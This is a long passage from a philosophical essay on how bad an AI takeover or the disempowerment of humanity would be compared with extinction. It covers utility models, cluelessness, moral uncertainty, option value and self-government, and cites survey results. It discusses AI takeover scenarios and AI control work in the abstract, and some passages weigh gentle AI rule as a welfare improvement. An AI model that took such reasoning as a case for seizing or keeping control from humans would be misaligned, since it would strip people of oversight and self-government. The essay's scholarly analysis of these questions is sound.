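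The planner's utility from consumption C is:

**u(C) = (C¹⁻ᶿ − 1) / (1 − θ)**

The higher θ is, the faster the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. When θ is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, C, and rises without limit, but when θ is 2, it is 1 − 1/C and never reaches 1. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, the planner accepts up to a 45% chance of immediate extinction if θ is 1, but only about 1 in 100,000 if θ is 2. Growiec and Prettner consider 2 the realistic value.

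This difference depends on how well off people are at the start. The published results imply that people begin with about 47,000 times the consumption at which life is worth nothing. If θ is 2, they already have 99.998% of the highest possible utility, so unlimited wealth could add almost nothing. The last row of the table below gives Growiec and Prettner's results, and the other rows apply their formula to lower starting consumption.

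| Starting consumption, as a multiple of the zero point | Acceptable risk if θ = 1 | Acceptable risk if θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 77% | 5.5% |
| 100 | 64% | 0.5% |
| 47,000 | 45% | 0.001% |

A planner who would accept the gamble would still give up a lot to make it safer. With θ at 1, removing a 10% chance of immediate extinction is worth permanently giving up 87.5% of consumption. Growiec and Prettner conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

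The model can't be used to judge whether disempowerment is as bad as extinction, because it assigns both a utility of zero. If we assume instead that AI systems take over and let everyone keep their present consumption forever, the loss compared with the best outcome is about 48% when θ is 1, and about 0.002% when θ is 2. Setting θ to 2 therefore makes the planner refuse almost any risk of extinction but treat this kind of disempowerment as almost harmless. This is partly because utility in the model depends only on consumption, which leaves out anything else people might lose.

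### Futures with infinite value

Expected value gives no clear answer if the future might contain infinite value. If there is any chance of infinitely many happy lives, and none of infinite misery, the expected total is infinite. Applying Greaves's inequality may then require subtracting infinity from infinity, which has no definite result. If infinite happiness and infinite misery are both possible, the expected total is itself undefined.

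Infinite value is a particular problem for fanatics, who prefer a tiny chance of some huge finite prize to any certain finite good. An infinite prize is better still, so they must also prefer any chance of infinite value to the certain good. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who could build a magnificent utopia and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. If they were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly all their resources to looking for a way to achieve infinite value, and might never stop.

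One proposed repair is to compare options case by case before averaging. A game that always pays one more than the St Petersburg game also has an infinite expected value, but under the philosopher Mark Colyvan's relative expectation theory it is better by exactly 1. Similarly, if infinitely many aliens are happy whatever happens on Earth, we can leave them out, and a loss of 37 points from a takeover is still a loss of 37. The repair doesn't help if the takeover changes the chance that our own descendants will create infinite value.

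Other philosophers add up the value within a region of space and time, and judge one future better than another if its total stays ahead as the region grows. By this method, a universe with a happy person at every star beats one with a happy person at every second star. But if there are infinitely many stars, we could turn the second universe into the first just by moving people, and it is hard to see why their location should matter so much.

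We could also say that a future is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This works when the same people exist in both futures, but it can't compare the different populations that would exist under human control and after a takeover. Putting an upper limit on utility gives infinite futures a finite value in decisions, but brings back the problems of timidity.

Bostrom suggests that the same actions might be best whether or not we take infinite value into account, because a flourishing civilisation would be well placed to achieve infinite value if that is possible. Beckstead and Thomas find this fairly plausible, but note that it would change our reasons for acting. The main reason to prevent climate change might become the chance that somebody later finds a way to create infinite value. Bostrom's argument also gives little guidance about disempowerment, since AI successors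 might be better than humans at finding a way to do this, and might use it for something worthless or terrible.

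## Acting when neither the probabilities nor the values are known

Even if every possible future has a finite value, we may not know enough to calculate an expected value. In the examples so far, each outcome had one probability and one value. But we often can't say whether an action makes a takeover more or less likely, and people disagree about which moral theory should determine the values.

### Effects that nobody can foresee

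If we judge actions by all their consequences, we seem to have no idea which actions are best, because almost anything we do changes who is later born, and most of the consequences come long after anyone could have predicted them. Philosophers call this problem cluelessness. The philosopher James Lenman described it in 2000, and Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, illustrates it with a story told by the priest Max Tremmel. According to Tremmel, his predecessor at Passau cathedral, Johann Kühberger, said he had saved another boy, Adolf Hitler, from drowning in the Danube.

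Greaves argues in *Cluelessness* (2016) that an action's unforeseeable effects neither fade with time nor cancel out. Suppose an action has 10,000 later effects of equal size, each as likely to be good as bad. On average, the net result will be about 80 times the size of a single effect, in one direction or the other, and it would be larger still with more effects. However, helping somebody across the road is no more likely to lead to a future dictator than refusing to help, so that possibility does not affect which act has the higher expected value. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and considers it harmless.

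Greaves's argument needs a principle of indifference, under which two possibilities are equally likely if we have no more reason to expect one than the other. Lenman rejected the principle, which can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that a book's cover has a single colour, dividing the possibilities into red and not red gives red a probability of one half, but dividing them into ten colours gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that we should restrict the principle rather than abandon it, because even the analysis of medical trials relies on something like it.

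Complex cluelessness is harder to dismiss. In these cases we have reasons to expect both large long-run benefits and large long-run harms, and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes malaria nets. Saving children's lives may increase the later population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population might damage the environment but also produce more inventions. These arguments don't mirror each other as the two stories about the road do, so we can't assume that they balance. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that the distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse than Greaves believes.

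Mogensen compares the malaria charity with one that grants wishes to seriously ill children. The malaria charity seems obviously better, since it could save a young child's life for about $4,500, while a wish costs about $7,500 on average. But even a change of a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point in the risk of human extinction could matter more than all the lives the charity's nets save directly, and we don't know whether the nets raise that risk or lower it.

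Attempts to prevent disempowerment raise the same difficulty. *Should you go with your best guess?* describes someone trying to decide whether a pause in AI development would reduce existential risk. A pause could give safety researchers more time, but it could also come too early, while AI systems are still too different from the dangerous ones, or only the more careful developers might obey it. After much thought, this person can't say that the pause is more likely to help than to harm, or that the two are equally likely.

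### When an act has a range of expected values

One response is to represent a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. An action then has a range of expected values, one for each distribution.

Suppose, as before, that a future under human control is worth 39, one under AI successors is worth 10, and extinction is worth 0. A slowdown in AI development would lower the chance of an AI takeover by two percentage points. It would also increase rivalry between the great powers, so in some of the cases where it prevents a takeover, a war would drive humanity extinct instead. We can't tell from the evidence how often this would happen. If it never happened, the slowdown would add 0.02 × (39 − 10) = 0.58 points of expected value. If it always happened, the slowdown would subtract 0.02 × (10 − 0) = 0.20 points. The slowdown is better than doing nothing if war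 causes extinction in fewer than about 74% of these cases.

The table compares it with three other options. All the numbers are invented.

| Option | If war never follows | If war always follows |
|---|---|---|
| Slow AI development | +0.58 | −0.20 |
| Negotiate arms control | −0.05 | +0.40 |
| Fund a small, safe project | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

Several rules for choosing are available:

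- On the maximality rule, an option is permissible unless some single alternative has a higher expected value on every distribution. This excludes only doing nothing, because the small project is always better.
- On a stricter rule, an option must also be the best one on at least one distribution. This excludes the small project too.
- On the maxmin rule, we choose the option whose lowest expected value is highest. This selects the small project.

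The last two rules give opposite results for the small project. Averaging the two columns would favour the slowdown, at 0.19 against 0.175 for arms control. But giving the war column 52% of the weight instead of 50% would favour arms control. People use a range because they see no good reason to prefer either weighting.

Mogensen thinks each rule has faults but that maximality may still be correct. The maxmin rule makes people act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct, and it can even require them to pay to avoid free information. Maximality can let people pass up a sure gain when they make choices in sequence. The philosopher Adam Elga imagines two bets on a claim whose probability might be anything from 10% to 80%. One pays $15 if the claim is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, yet maximality lets a person decline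 each in turn.

The same idea can sometimes reduce cluelessness. If the effects in the table add up, a government that slows AI development and negotiates arms control gains 0.53 points if war never follows and 0.20 if it always does. The combination beats doing nothing whatever the probability of war, though the slowdown alone doesn't. So it is a mistake to judge each policy separately and give up when none is clearly good.

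A little new evidence usually won't resolve this kind of uncertainty. *Should you go with your best guess?* mentions the nearly 34,000 people who signed an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. If the number rose to 40,000, someone who gave weight to the signatories' opinion would have slightly more reason to support a pause. But if they had had no idea whether a pause would help, the extra signatures wouldn't be enough to change that. By contrast, someone who had thought help and harm exactly equally likely should now favour the pause.

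Carr (2019), in *Imprecise evidence without imprecise credences*, objects that choosing a range is as arbitrary as choosing a single number. If the chance that the slowdown leads to war is between 0% and 70%, the slowdown is better than doing nothing at every point in the range, but if the upper end is 80%, maximality permits either option. Someone who can't choose between 50% and 52% may find it no easier to choose between 70% and 80% as the upper end. Defenders of ranges reply that a rough range is still less arbitrary than an exact number. That seems right, but it doesn't help when the answer depends on exactly where the range ends.

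Greaves also points out that everyday choices, such as which job to take or whether to have children, involve strong reasons on both sides and no standard way of weighing them. Most people make these choices without feeling paralysed. She leaves open whether cluelessness about the far future is a deeper problem or something we should learn to live with.

We can sometimes judge how bad an event would be even when we know only a range of values. With a 50% threshold, a takeover is an existential catastrophe anywhere in the earlier range of 10–30% for what AI successors would achieve. But if their future might be worth as much as 25, against a baseline of 39, the loss could be only 36%, and we couldn't say whether the takeover would qualify. Even when we are sure that a takeover would be terrible, we may not know which actions make it less likely.

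### Outcomes nobody has thought of

DiGiovanni (2025), in *3. Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, argues that besides lacking probabilities, we haven't thought of some outcomes at all and can describe others only in broad terms. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" covers futures where humans keep 1% of the reachable universe and futures where they keep nothing. To calculate an expected value, we would have to decide how likely each version is and assign a value to the outcomes no one has thought of.

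DiGiovanni applies this to work on AI control, which tries to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they have bad goals. Such work might prevent a takeover, but it might also make AI companies complacent. He supposes that it could lower the chance that AI systems disempower humanity and lock in their own values by as much as two percentage points, or raise it by as much as one. With the values used above, and with human control as the alternative, the result ranges from a gain of 0.58 to a loss of 0.29. He says that his numbers are arbitrary and are meant to be, because nobody has good grounds for a narrower range.

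Looking harder for missing possibilities may not solve the problem, because we don't discover them at random. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons why acting would help, while others may notice mainly what could go wrong. We can't correct for these biases without knowing their overall direction.

In a later summary, DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, sets out the argument in three premises:

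1. To prefer one action to another on impartial grounds, we need reason to think that an ideal version of ourselves, able to add up all the consequences, would give it a higher expected value.
2. If our understanding of the consequences is too coarse, we have no such reason.
3. Our understanding of the consequences across the whole universe is that coarse.

He concludes that we are never justified in preferring one action to another because of its total consequences.

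Critics have attacked every premise. Greaves and MacAskill deny that any plausible range of probabilities undermines the case for working on the long-run future. They think, for instance, that no reasonable distribution implies that reducing AI risk saves as little as a thousandth of a life per $100. DiGiovanni answers that they underestimate the chance of doing harm. Others say that effects we haven't thought of should cancel out in expectation, since we don't know whether they are good or bad. DiGiovanni replies that each effect we discover should change what we expect the undiscovered ones to be like, so they won't keep cancelling out in expectation.

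Another objection is that ordinary decisions also involve vague models and surprises, yet we aren't clueless about them. DiGiovanni answers that we become clueless only when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details, and that in everyday life we have a good understanding of causes or a record of success in similar cases. This distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't obviously make us clueless about every effort to prevent disempowerment. Testing whether a particular AI system deceives its developers is much closer to ordinary engineering than to predicting how a galactic civilisation would develop. But to claim that such tests improve the far future, we need that kind of long-range prediction too.

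In August 2026, the EA Forum held a competition for critiques of these arguments and received 76 essays. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett, 2026) reports that Elliott Thornley won first prize, but that the judges withheld an additional award of up to $50,000 because the entries hadn't significantly changed their minds. The judges included Mogensen and DiGiovanni, so the verdict is weak evidence about how good the critiques were.

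If DiGiovanni is right, we can still act on other values, such as honesty and compassion. We could also set aside the consequences we are clueless about and base our choices on the rest. He thinks this would arguably favour work with near-term benefits. But anyone who ignored the far future would have much less reason to fear comfortable disempowerment than a takeover that might kill people alive today, just as someone with a person-affecting view would.

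### Uncertainty about what matters

We would face a second problem even if we knew exactly what each action would lead to, because we might not know which moral theory is right. One popular proposal is to treat moral theories like possible states of the world and maximise expected choiceworthiness. An option's choiceworthiness on a theory is how strongly that theory supports choosing it. We multiply this by the probability that the theory is true and add up the results:

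**Expected choiceworthiness of A = p₁ × V₁(A) + p₂ × V₂(A) + …**

Here p₁ is the probability of the first theory and V₁(A) is the value it gives to option A.

In future C from the earlier comparison, AI systems take control, everyone alive today lives out a good life, and 1 trillion people live later. In future D, AI successors painlessly kill everyone alive today, and 100 trillion good artificial lives follow. Suppose we give equal credence to the total view, on which all these lives count, and a narrow person-affecting view, on which only the eight billion people alive today count.

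| | Total view | Person-affecting view | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Counting lives** | | | |
| C | 1 trillion | 8 billion | About 0.5 trillion |
| D | 100 trillion | 0 | 50 trillion |
| **Scaling each theory from 0 to 1** | | | |
| C | 0.01 | 1 | 0.505 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

If we count lives, D's expected value is about 100 times C's, even though we are only 50% confident in the theory that favours D. If we instead score extinction as 0 and the better of the two futures as 1 on each theory, C has the higher expected value, 0.505 to 0.5. The facts and our confidence in the theories are the same in both calculations.

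Counting lives assumes that saving a living person is equally important on both theories. On this assumption, D is the better choice even if we think the total view has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being true. If D contained a thousand times as many lives, a 1 in 12 million chance would be enough. Hilary Greaves and Toby Ord showed in *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (2017) that, generally, as the number of lives at stake grows, maximising expected choiceworthiness increasingly favours the options that the total view and critical-level views support, even if we think those views unlikely.

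A defender of the person-affecting view can reject the shared unit. If saving each living person mattered more than about 12,000 times as much on that view as adding a person does on the total view, C would be the better choice. We can't determine from either theory whether it does, because each compares outcomes only on its own scale.

### Putting theories on one scale

*Beyond Existential Risk* surveys ways to choose a common scale. We could make all theories agree on:

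- the distance between the best and worst possible outcomes;
- the distance between the best possible outcome and one worth zero;
- the distance between the worst possible outcome and one worth zero;
- how widely value varies across outcomes, as measured by the variance;
- the difference between two chosen outcomes, such as the actual world and one in which you also stubbed your toe today.

MacAskill and Assadi report that philosophers don't agree on which method is correct, or even on whether such comparisons mean anything.

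Scaling each theory's values from 0 to 1 stops large populations from dominating, but the result can depend on which outcomes we include. If we leave out extinction, C becomes the worst outcome on the total view and scores 0, so C and D tie at 0.5. If we add a future in which everyone alive today dies and 1,000 trillion good lives follow, D's score on the total view falls to 0.1. C then wins by about 0.5 to 0.05, although neither C nor D has changed. Including every physically possible outcome would keep the scale constant, but it would make our choice depend on the limits of physics.

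Matching theories by variance or by a chosen pair of outcomes has a different problem. Suppose the best use of resources might be 1,000, 100,000 or 10 billion times better than typical uses, and we give these views probabilities of 10%, 1% and 0.1%. They would then contribute 100, 1,000 and 10 million to the average, so the least likely view would matter most. This is the same problem as fanaticism, except that unlikely theories dominate instead of unlikely events. MacAskill and Assadi think it would be irrational for our confidence to fall quickly enough, as the views become more extreme, to prevent this. The average may grow without limit as we consider ever more extreme views, which they take as a sign that these methods give too much weight to theories with enormous stakes.

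*The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) describes Bostrom's idea of a moral parliament, which avoids putting all moral theories on one scale. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely we think it is to be true, and the delegates bargain before they vote. In Bostrom's version, they bargain as though each option's chance of winning equalled its share of the votes, so that a majority can't ignore everyone else.

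In our example, each theory would have half the delegates. The delegates would have good reason to look for a future in which everyone alive today survives and nearly 100 trillion artificial lives follow. That would satisfy the person-affecting delegates completely, and the others would give up almost nothing. Greenblatt estimates that sparing humans would take well under a billionth of the resources of expanding AI systems, which suggests such a compromise might be possible. But if C and D were the only options, the delegates would have nothing to trade, and the parliament would be split 50–50.

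### Keeping the option open

Uncertainty about values may be a reason to avoid decisions we can't reverse. If humans stay in control, they might later discover which moral theory is right and change course. If the total view is right, they could create trillions of artificial lives without first killing anyone. If they came to think that happy lives can't make up for miserable ones, they could decide not to expand into space. A permanent AI takeover would remove these choices. This option-value argument is appealing because people with very different moral theories can accept it.

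The value of waiting depends on whether humans would use the time to find the right theory of value and then act on it. Suppose that handing the future to carefully chosen AI successors today would be worth 100 on one theory and 0 on another, and that both theories are equally likely. Handing over now is then worth 50 in expectation, assuming we can put the theories on one scale. If humans wait, they have a 90% chance of surviving until they are ready to decide, and the future is worth 0 if they don't survive. If they do, the future is worth 100 if they have found the right theory and act on it, and 10 otherwise. Waiting is better only if the chance that they do both, given that they survive, is above about 51%. A 70% chance of finding the right theory and a 70% chance of then acting on it would not be enough, since the chance of both is only 49%.

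The argument is much stronger against a takeover by AI systems with unknown goals. If such a takeover would leave a future worth 10, keeping humans in control is better as long as they have more than about a 1% chance of finding the right theory and acting on it. Even people with a low opinion of humanity's moral progress can probably accept that the chance is that high.

But people could keep control and still lose the chance to change their minds. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that future decision-makers might irreversibly commit resources to some purpose, after which moral arguments could make no difference. A human dictator who did this would destroy as much option value as an AI takeover. AI successors who kept thinking about ethics and stayed willing to change course would preserve some option value, even without humans in charge. The argument therefore supports keeping civilisation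 able to correct its mistakes, and it supports human control only if humans are more likely than their successors to correct them.

Waiting also has disadvantages, and how large they are depends on the moral theory, as with the timing of superintelligence. On the total view, a century of reflection is a tiny part of the future, but on a person-affecting view, nearly everyone whose interests count today would be dead by the end of it.

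More time won't necessarily resolve cluelessness either. *Should you go with your best guess?* points out that research on the questions we can answer may be futile if the decision still depends on the ones we can't. In the example of slowing AI development, years of study might show that war would follow in 20% to 90% of the cases where the slowdown prevented a takeover, instead of anywhere from 0% to 100%. But the slowdown becomes worse than doing nothing at about 74%, so we still wouldn't know whether to support it.

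## What is lost besides expected value

Nearly all the calculations so far have counted welfare, as points or as lives. Suppose AI systems take permanent control of civilisation without hurting anyone, and people alive today and their descendants live longer, happier lives than they otherwise would have. The future is worth 45, instead of 39 under human control. By welfare alone, this takeover is an improvement of about 15%, but many people would still object to it. Defenders of the expected-value measure can reply that we should give a value to whatever these people think is missing and add it to the total, which works for some objections but not for others.

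### Being ruled by something kind

One objection is that people have a claim to govern themselves, even if somebody else would do it better. Most people now think colonial rule was wrong, and would think so even if a colonial government had run better hospitals than an independent one would have. The claim is harder to make for humanity as a whole, which has never governed itself as a group. Someone living under a dictatorship today has almost no say in how civilisation develops, so in a gentle takeover they would mainly lose the hope of getting one.

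A related objection is about domination. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that you are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in your choices arbitrarily, even if they never use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. Power isn't arbitrary in this sense if the people subject to it can force whoever holds it to respect their interests, for example through courts and elections.

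Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that making a superintelligent AI friendly wouldn't prevent a disaster, because we would still be its slaves. It could harm us if it ever wanted to, and we would be relying on luck. He compares us to pets, which are still pets even if their owners are kind. He concludes that if AI research might lead to superintelligence, our concern for freedom is a strong reason to stop the research.

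In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, the philosopher Morgan Luck accepts that a friendly superintelligence might reduce our freedom, but denies that this would be bad if the right kind of agent did it. Such an agent would give us as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for good reasons. Luck compares this agent to God because it would be far more benevolent, powerful and intelligent than we are.

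Luck's reply depends on the AI having these qualities. Believers may be certain that God is good, but we would have to take an AI's goodness on trust, and republicans like Pettit object to depending on such trust. Humans could avoid domination by keeping the power to overrule the AI or switch it off, but then they wouldn't have been permanently disempowered.

### Putting a value on self-government

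If self-government is valuable in itself, we can add points for it. The gentle takeover raises welfare by 6 points, from 39 to 45, so it makes the future worse if self-government is worth more than 6. With a 50% threshold, the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe only if self-government is worth more than 51 points, because at 51 the baseline is 39 + 51 = 90 and the takeover leaves half of that, 45. With a 90% threshold, self-government must be worth more than 411 points.

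Someone who calls the gentle takeover an existential catastrophe therefore has to value self-government more than all the welfare in the human-led future, which makes a free future more than twice as good as an equally happy one under AI rule. Some people may believe this, but it is a much stronger claim than the claim that freedom matters.

We could also subtract points for domination instead of adding them for self-government. The difference between human control and AI rule would stay the same, but both would compare differently with extinction, in which nobody governs or is dominated. The table shows comfortable disempowerment, which was worth 2 in the earlier example.

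| How self-government counts | Human control | Comfortable disempowerment | Share of the baseline lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 39 | 2 | 95% |
| Self-government adds 10 | 49 | 2 | 96% |
| Domination subtracts 10 | 39 | −8 | 121% |

In the last row, comfortable disempowerment is worse than everyone dying. That seems wrong if the people living under it are glad to be alive, so it is probably better to count self-government as something good that they lack.

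Population size also matters. If self-government is a single good that a civilisation has or lacks, its value might stay the same however many people there are. In a future with a thousand times as much welfare, the gentle takeover gains 6,000 points, and a fixed 51 points for self-government would hardly count. If each self-governing person adds value, the total grows with the population, but then self-governing AI successors would add value too. A trillion of them could add far more than ten billion humans. People who object to AI rule usually want humans to govern themselves, but there is no obvious reason for an impartial value function to depend on which beings govern.

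### Projects that need successors

The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that much of what we do depends on other people living after us. In *Death and the Afterlife*, he asks readers to imagine that they will live a normal lifespan but the Earth will be destroyed thirty days after they die. He also imagines, much as Schell did, that everyone has become infertile. In neither case would anyone die early, but Scheffler thinks many activities would come to seem pointless. Few people would keep looking for a cure for cancer if finding one would take longer than humanity had left.

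The gentle takeover leaves much of this intact because it doesn't remove our successors. Parents could still teach their children a language or a religion, and a choir could keep singing. But a researcher's work may lose its point if an AI already has the answer, and a political movement can't achieve much if humans no longer decide anything. Some projects belong to humanity as a whole. People began abolishing legally enforced social hierarchies only about 200 years ago, and we might want to finish that ourselves, even if AI rulers could create a just society for us.

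We can give broken projects a negative value and count the unhappiness that often follows, but this leaves out the special reason people have to care about their own projects. The philosopher Toby Handfield argues that the main reasons to prolong our species are partial, because they come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. He thinks any impartial reasons are likely to reverse eventually and favour ending the species. Our descendants might then face a conflict between a partial duty to live on and an impartial duty to die out. The expected-value measure, as people normally use it, gives no weight to the partial duty.

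If we gave each person a value function that puts extra weight on what they care about, there would be no single answer to how bad a takeover was. The same takeover might be a catastrophe by a human's value function and a great success by an AI successor's.

### Humanity's own value

Johann Frick defended the view that we have no reason to create people just because they would be happy, but he still thinks we have moral reasons to prevent extinction. As Fanciullo explains, Frick (2017) compares humanity to a natural wonder or a great work of art, which is valuable for its own sake. Valuing such things properly includes wanting them to survive. Valuing humanity in this way doesn't require making as many people as possible, just as someone who values a cathedral needn't want copies of it.

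This value is easy to add to the total, but adding it makes disempowerment look less like extinction. If humanity's survival is worth 20 points, human control is worth 59, comfortable disempowerment 22 and extinction 0 (ignoring the chance that humans in control would die out early). The loss from comfortable disempowerment is still 37 points, but that is 63% of the baseline instead of 95%. The gentle takeover is still an improvement, from 59 to 65, because humanity survives it.

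Someone might reply that humanity is valuable because it makes its own history. A species that survives only in zoos has lost something even if every animal is healthy, and humanity under AI rule might be in the same position. This reply appeals again to the value of self-government, and it also raises the question of what "humanity" means. *'Humanity'* points out that philosophers writing about extinction use the word in many different ways. AI successors can't continue humanity if the word means a biological species, but they might if it means a community of rational beings with a shared culture. In that second sense, even a takeover that killed every human need not destroy what Frick wants to preserve.

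### Complaints and rights

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, in *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017), doesn't start from the value of outcomes at all. She uses contractualism, on which an act is wrong if any principle allowing it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. She considers four reasons why causing extinction might be wrong:

- it would prevent many people from being born;
- it would end civilisation and rational life;
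- it might kill people early or cause them physical pain;
- it might cause people psychological suffering, such as despair at having no successors.

In her view, only the last two make extinction wrong. People who never exist can't reject a principle, and the loss of civilisation gives someone a complaint only if it affects them. If everyone freely decided not to have children and nobody minded, extinction would wrong no one.

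By the same reasoning, the gentle takeover could be worse than this voluntary extinction. Everyone living under AI rule could complain that nobody asked them and that they can't remove their rulers. The total view ranks the takeover as better, because it leads to an enormous number of happy lives and voluntary extinction leads to none.

We can't give each of these complaints a number and add them up without changing the theory. Contractualists usually compare one person's complaint with another's, so a trillion people's mild inconvenience doesn't outweigh one person's torture. If we added complaints up, enough small ones would outweigh any large one, which many contractualists want to avoid. However, Finneron-Burns is explaining when it would be wrong to cause extinction. An asteroid wrongs nobody, but we may still want to say how bad its impact would be.

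Rights raise a similar problem. AI systems might take over by deceiving people and seizing their property, or developers might knowingly hand over control without anyone else's consent. Robert Nozick argued that rights limit what each of us may do, even when breaking them would prevent more violations by others. Subtracting the same amount of value for each violation would not capture this limit. Suppose a government could seize control of all AI development by force, and that this would prevent two similar seizures by other groups. By that measure the government should go ahead, because there would be one violation instead of two.

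A defender of the measure can accept this and say that it is only meant to show how bad an event is, while rights determine what people may do about it. That seems reasonable, but it limits what follows from the comparison with extinction. Even if losing control were as bad as everyone dying, it wouldn't follow that a government may do anything it likes to prevent that loss.

### Whose values the measure contains

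In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object to the values that people normally put into the measure. They think a "techno-utopian approach" has dominated the study of existential risk. This approach combines total utilitarianism, a strong priority for the long-run future, and transhumanism, the view that there is value in exploring forms of life beyond present human biology. Like Arepo, they object that Bostrom's definition puts a long, good future on Earth without major technological progress in the same class as extinction, and they doubt that many people would agree with that classification.

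Cremer and Kemp's evidence that few people share these values is suggestive but limited. In one survey, 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the view that only consequences determine what is right, and total utilitarians are presumably a small part of that group. A 2007 survey of World Transhumanist Association members received 760 responses, 90% of them from men. It covered only members, so it doesn't measure how many other people would accept some of the association's ideas. Cremer and Kemp add that an unpopular view can still be right, but they argue that it is risky to let a small and powerful group's values decide what counts as a threat to everyone.

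The usual reply is that "value" in the definition is a placeholder. We can use any axiology, including one on which equality, virtue or wild nature matters more than happiness. Cremer and Kemp accept that the definitions based on expected value and lost potential are neutral in theory, but give several reasons why this doesn't help much in practice:

- Writers still describe humanity's potential in terms of space settlement and advanced technology. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as an existential catastrophe, though someone who cares mainly about freedom or equality might not.
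- Ord wants humanity to reach safety first and then reflect on what its potential is. But we need some idea of what is valuable to know what we are trying to be safe from.
- Preventing one danger can mean accepting another. Bostrom has argued that some threats might require extreme surveillance and policing, which an authoritarian state could take over.
- Leaving value undefined can hide a researcher's moral assumptions, whereas Bostrom's explicit ones are at least easy to see and reject.

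The second reason is less convincing for disempowerment than for some other threats, because we can know that losing control would stop us from acting on later discoveries without knowing what those discoveries would be. The third is more serious. A surveillance state might prevent extinction by disempowering nearly everyone, and whether that is a good trade depends on how much we value self-government.

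The placeholder reply is right about the definition. Someone who cares only about equality can use Greaves's inequality if they can say how much better one future is than another. But that requirement excludes a wide person-affecting view that gives no single value to each future, and a view on which no amount of happiness makes up for torture. A contractualist can use the inequality only to judge how bad an event is, and would have to get the values from somewhere else.

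The reply that the measure is neutral also holds only until someone puts in numbers. The 95% loss from comfortable disempowerment depends on giving that future only 2 points, and a person who saw little harm in a comfortable life without power would give it many more. Estimates such as 10¹⁶ future lives imply enormous stakes only if the value of those lives adds up, so using them to show that existential risk is overwhelmingly important is not neutral either.

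Cremer and Kemp propose studying how likely catastrophes are separately from how bad extinction and different forms of society would be. This would help with surveys such as the AI Impacts survey, whose main question mixes the two. Cremer and Kemp also suggest starting with dystopias that most moral theories reject. A cruel AI regime would clearly qualify, but the gentle takeover might not. Anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing it would still have to combine its likelihood with its badness.

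### What people think about losing the future

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, tested whether ordinary people share Parfit's view of extinction. The figures that Shulman and Thornley reported come from this study. Participants ranked no catastrophe, a catastrophe killing 80% of people and one killing 100% from best to worst. Those who put them in that order then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

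Some participants in Britain and the United States saw other versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe sterilised people instead of killing them. A third included a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, and in a fourth, survivors would have a very long and happy future. The table shows the percentage of those who gave the expected ranking who found extinction uniquely bad.

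| Version | Britain | United States | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Long-term reminder | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The samples contained 1,251, 855, 196 and 71 people. The last group is small, and the researchers recruited it through an effective altruism newsletter and social media groups about existential risk, so its answers are weak evidence of what other people think.

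Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the immediate deaths and neglect the long-term consequences. That probably explains part of the result, but the basic version didn't specify that humanity would recover after losing 80% of its members, and Parfit's comparison depends on recovery. The version with the very good future specified both a full recovery and that extinction would destroy all human knowledge and culture. The higher percentages may therefore partly reflect concern for culture or confidence in recovery, as well as the extra happiness.

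The sterilisation version is the closest to comfortable disempowerment, because the future changes but nobody dies. It doubled the percentage of people in Britain who found extinction uniquely bad, but the smaller increase in the United States wasn't statistically significant. Even without deaths to think about, most people in both countries still didn't see extinction that way. They might answer differently about a takeover, which leaves people with descendants but takes away their power.

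In a separate sample of 183 Americans, 78% called extinction bad. When asked whether a new happy person makes the world better, participants answered 4.45 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the midpoint. This fits Cremer and Kemp's claim that most people don't hold the total view, although an average near the middle could also come from two groups who disagree strongly.

*Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2024) reports five studies with 2,147 people in the United States and China. Participants wanted society to spend much more on preventing extinction, but saw it as one important issue among several. The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5%, while people thought the chance would have to be around 30% for preventing extinction to be the very highest priority. Someone who accepted the usual calculations on the total view would set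 that threshold far lower. Arguments did little to change how important people thought extinction was compared with other issues.

That result is compatible with the large effects in the 2019 experiments because the questions were different. A person can agree that extinction would be uniquely bad after reading about a wonderful future and still want the government to spend more on hospitals. Schubert and colleagues found that people who did better on a test of careful thinking were more likely to find extinction uniquely bad. They suggest that reflection might lead more people to this view, but the correlation could have other causes, and careful thinkers can be wrong about ethics.

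These results can't show how much the future is worth. If most people neglect future generations, they may be mistaken, as many people once were about slavery. The results are better evidence of what voters would support and whether researchers' values are representative. They could also matter directly to a contractualist, because how strongly people object to living under AI rule affects how strong their complaint is. But surveys can reach only people alive today. Those born after a gentle takeover might grow up content with it, though Pettit's account implies that they would still be unfree.
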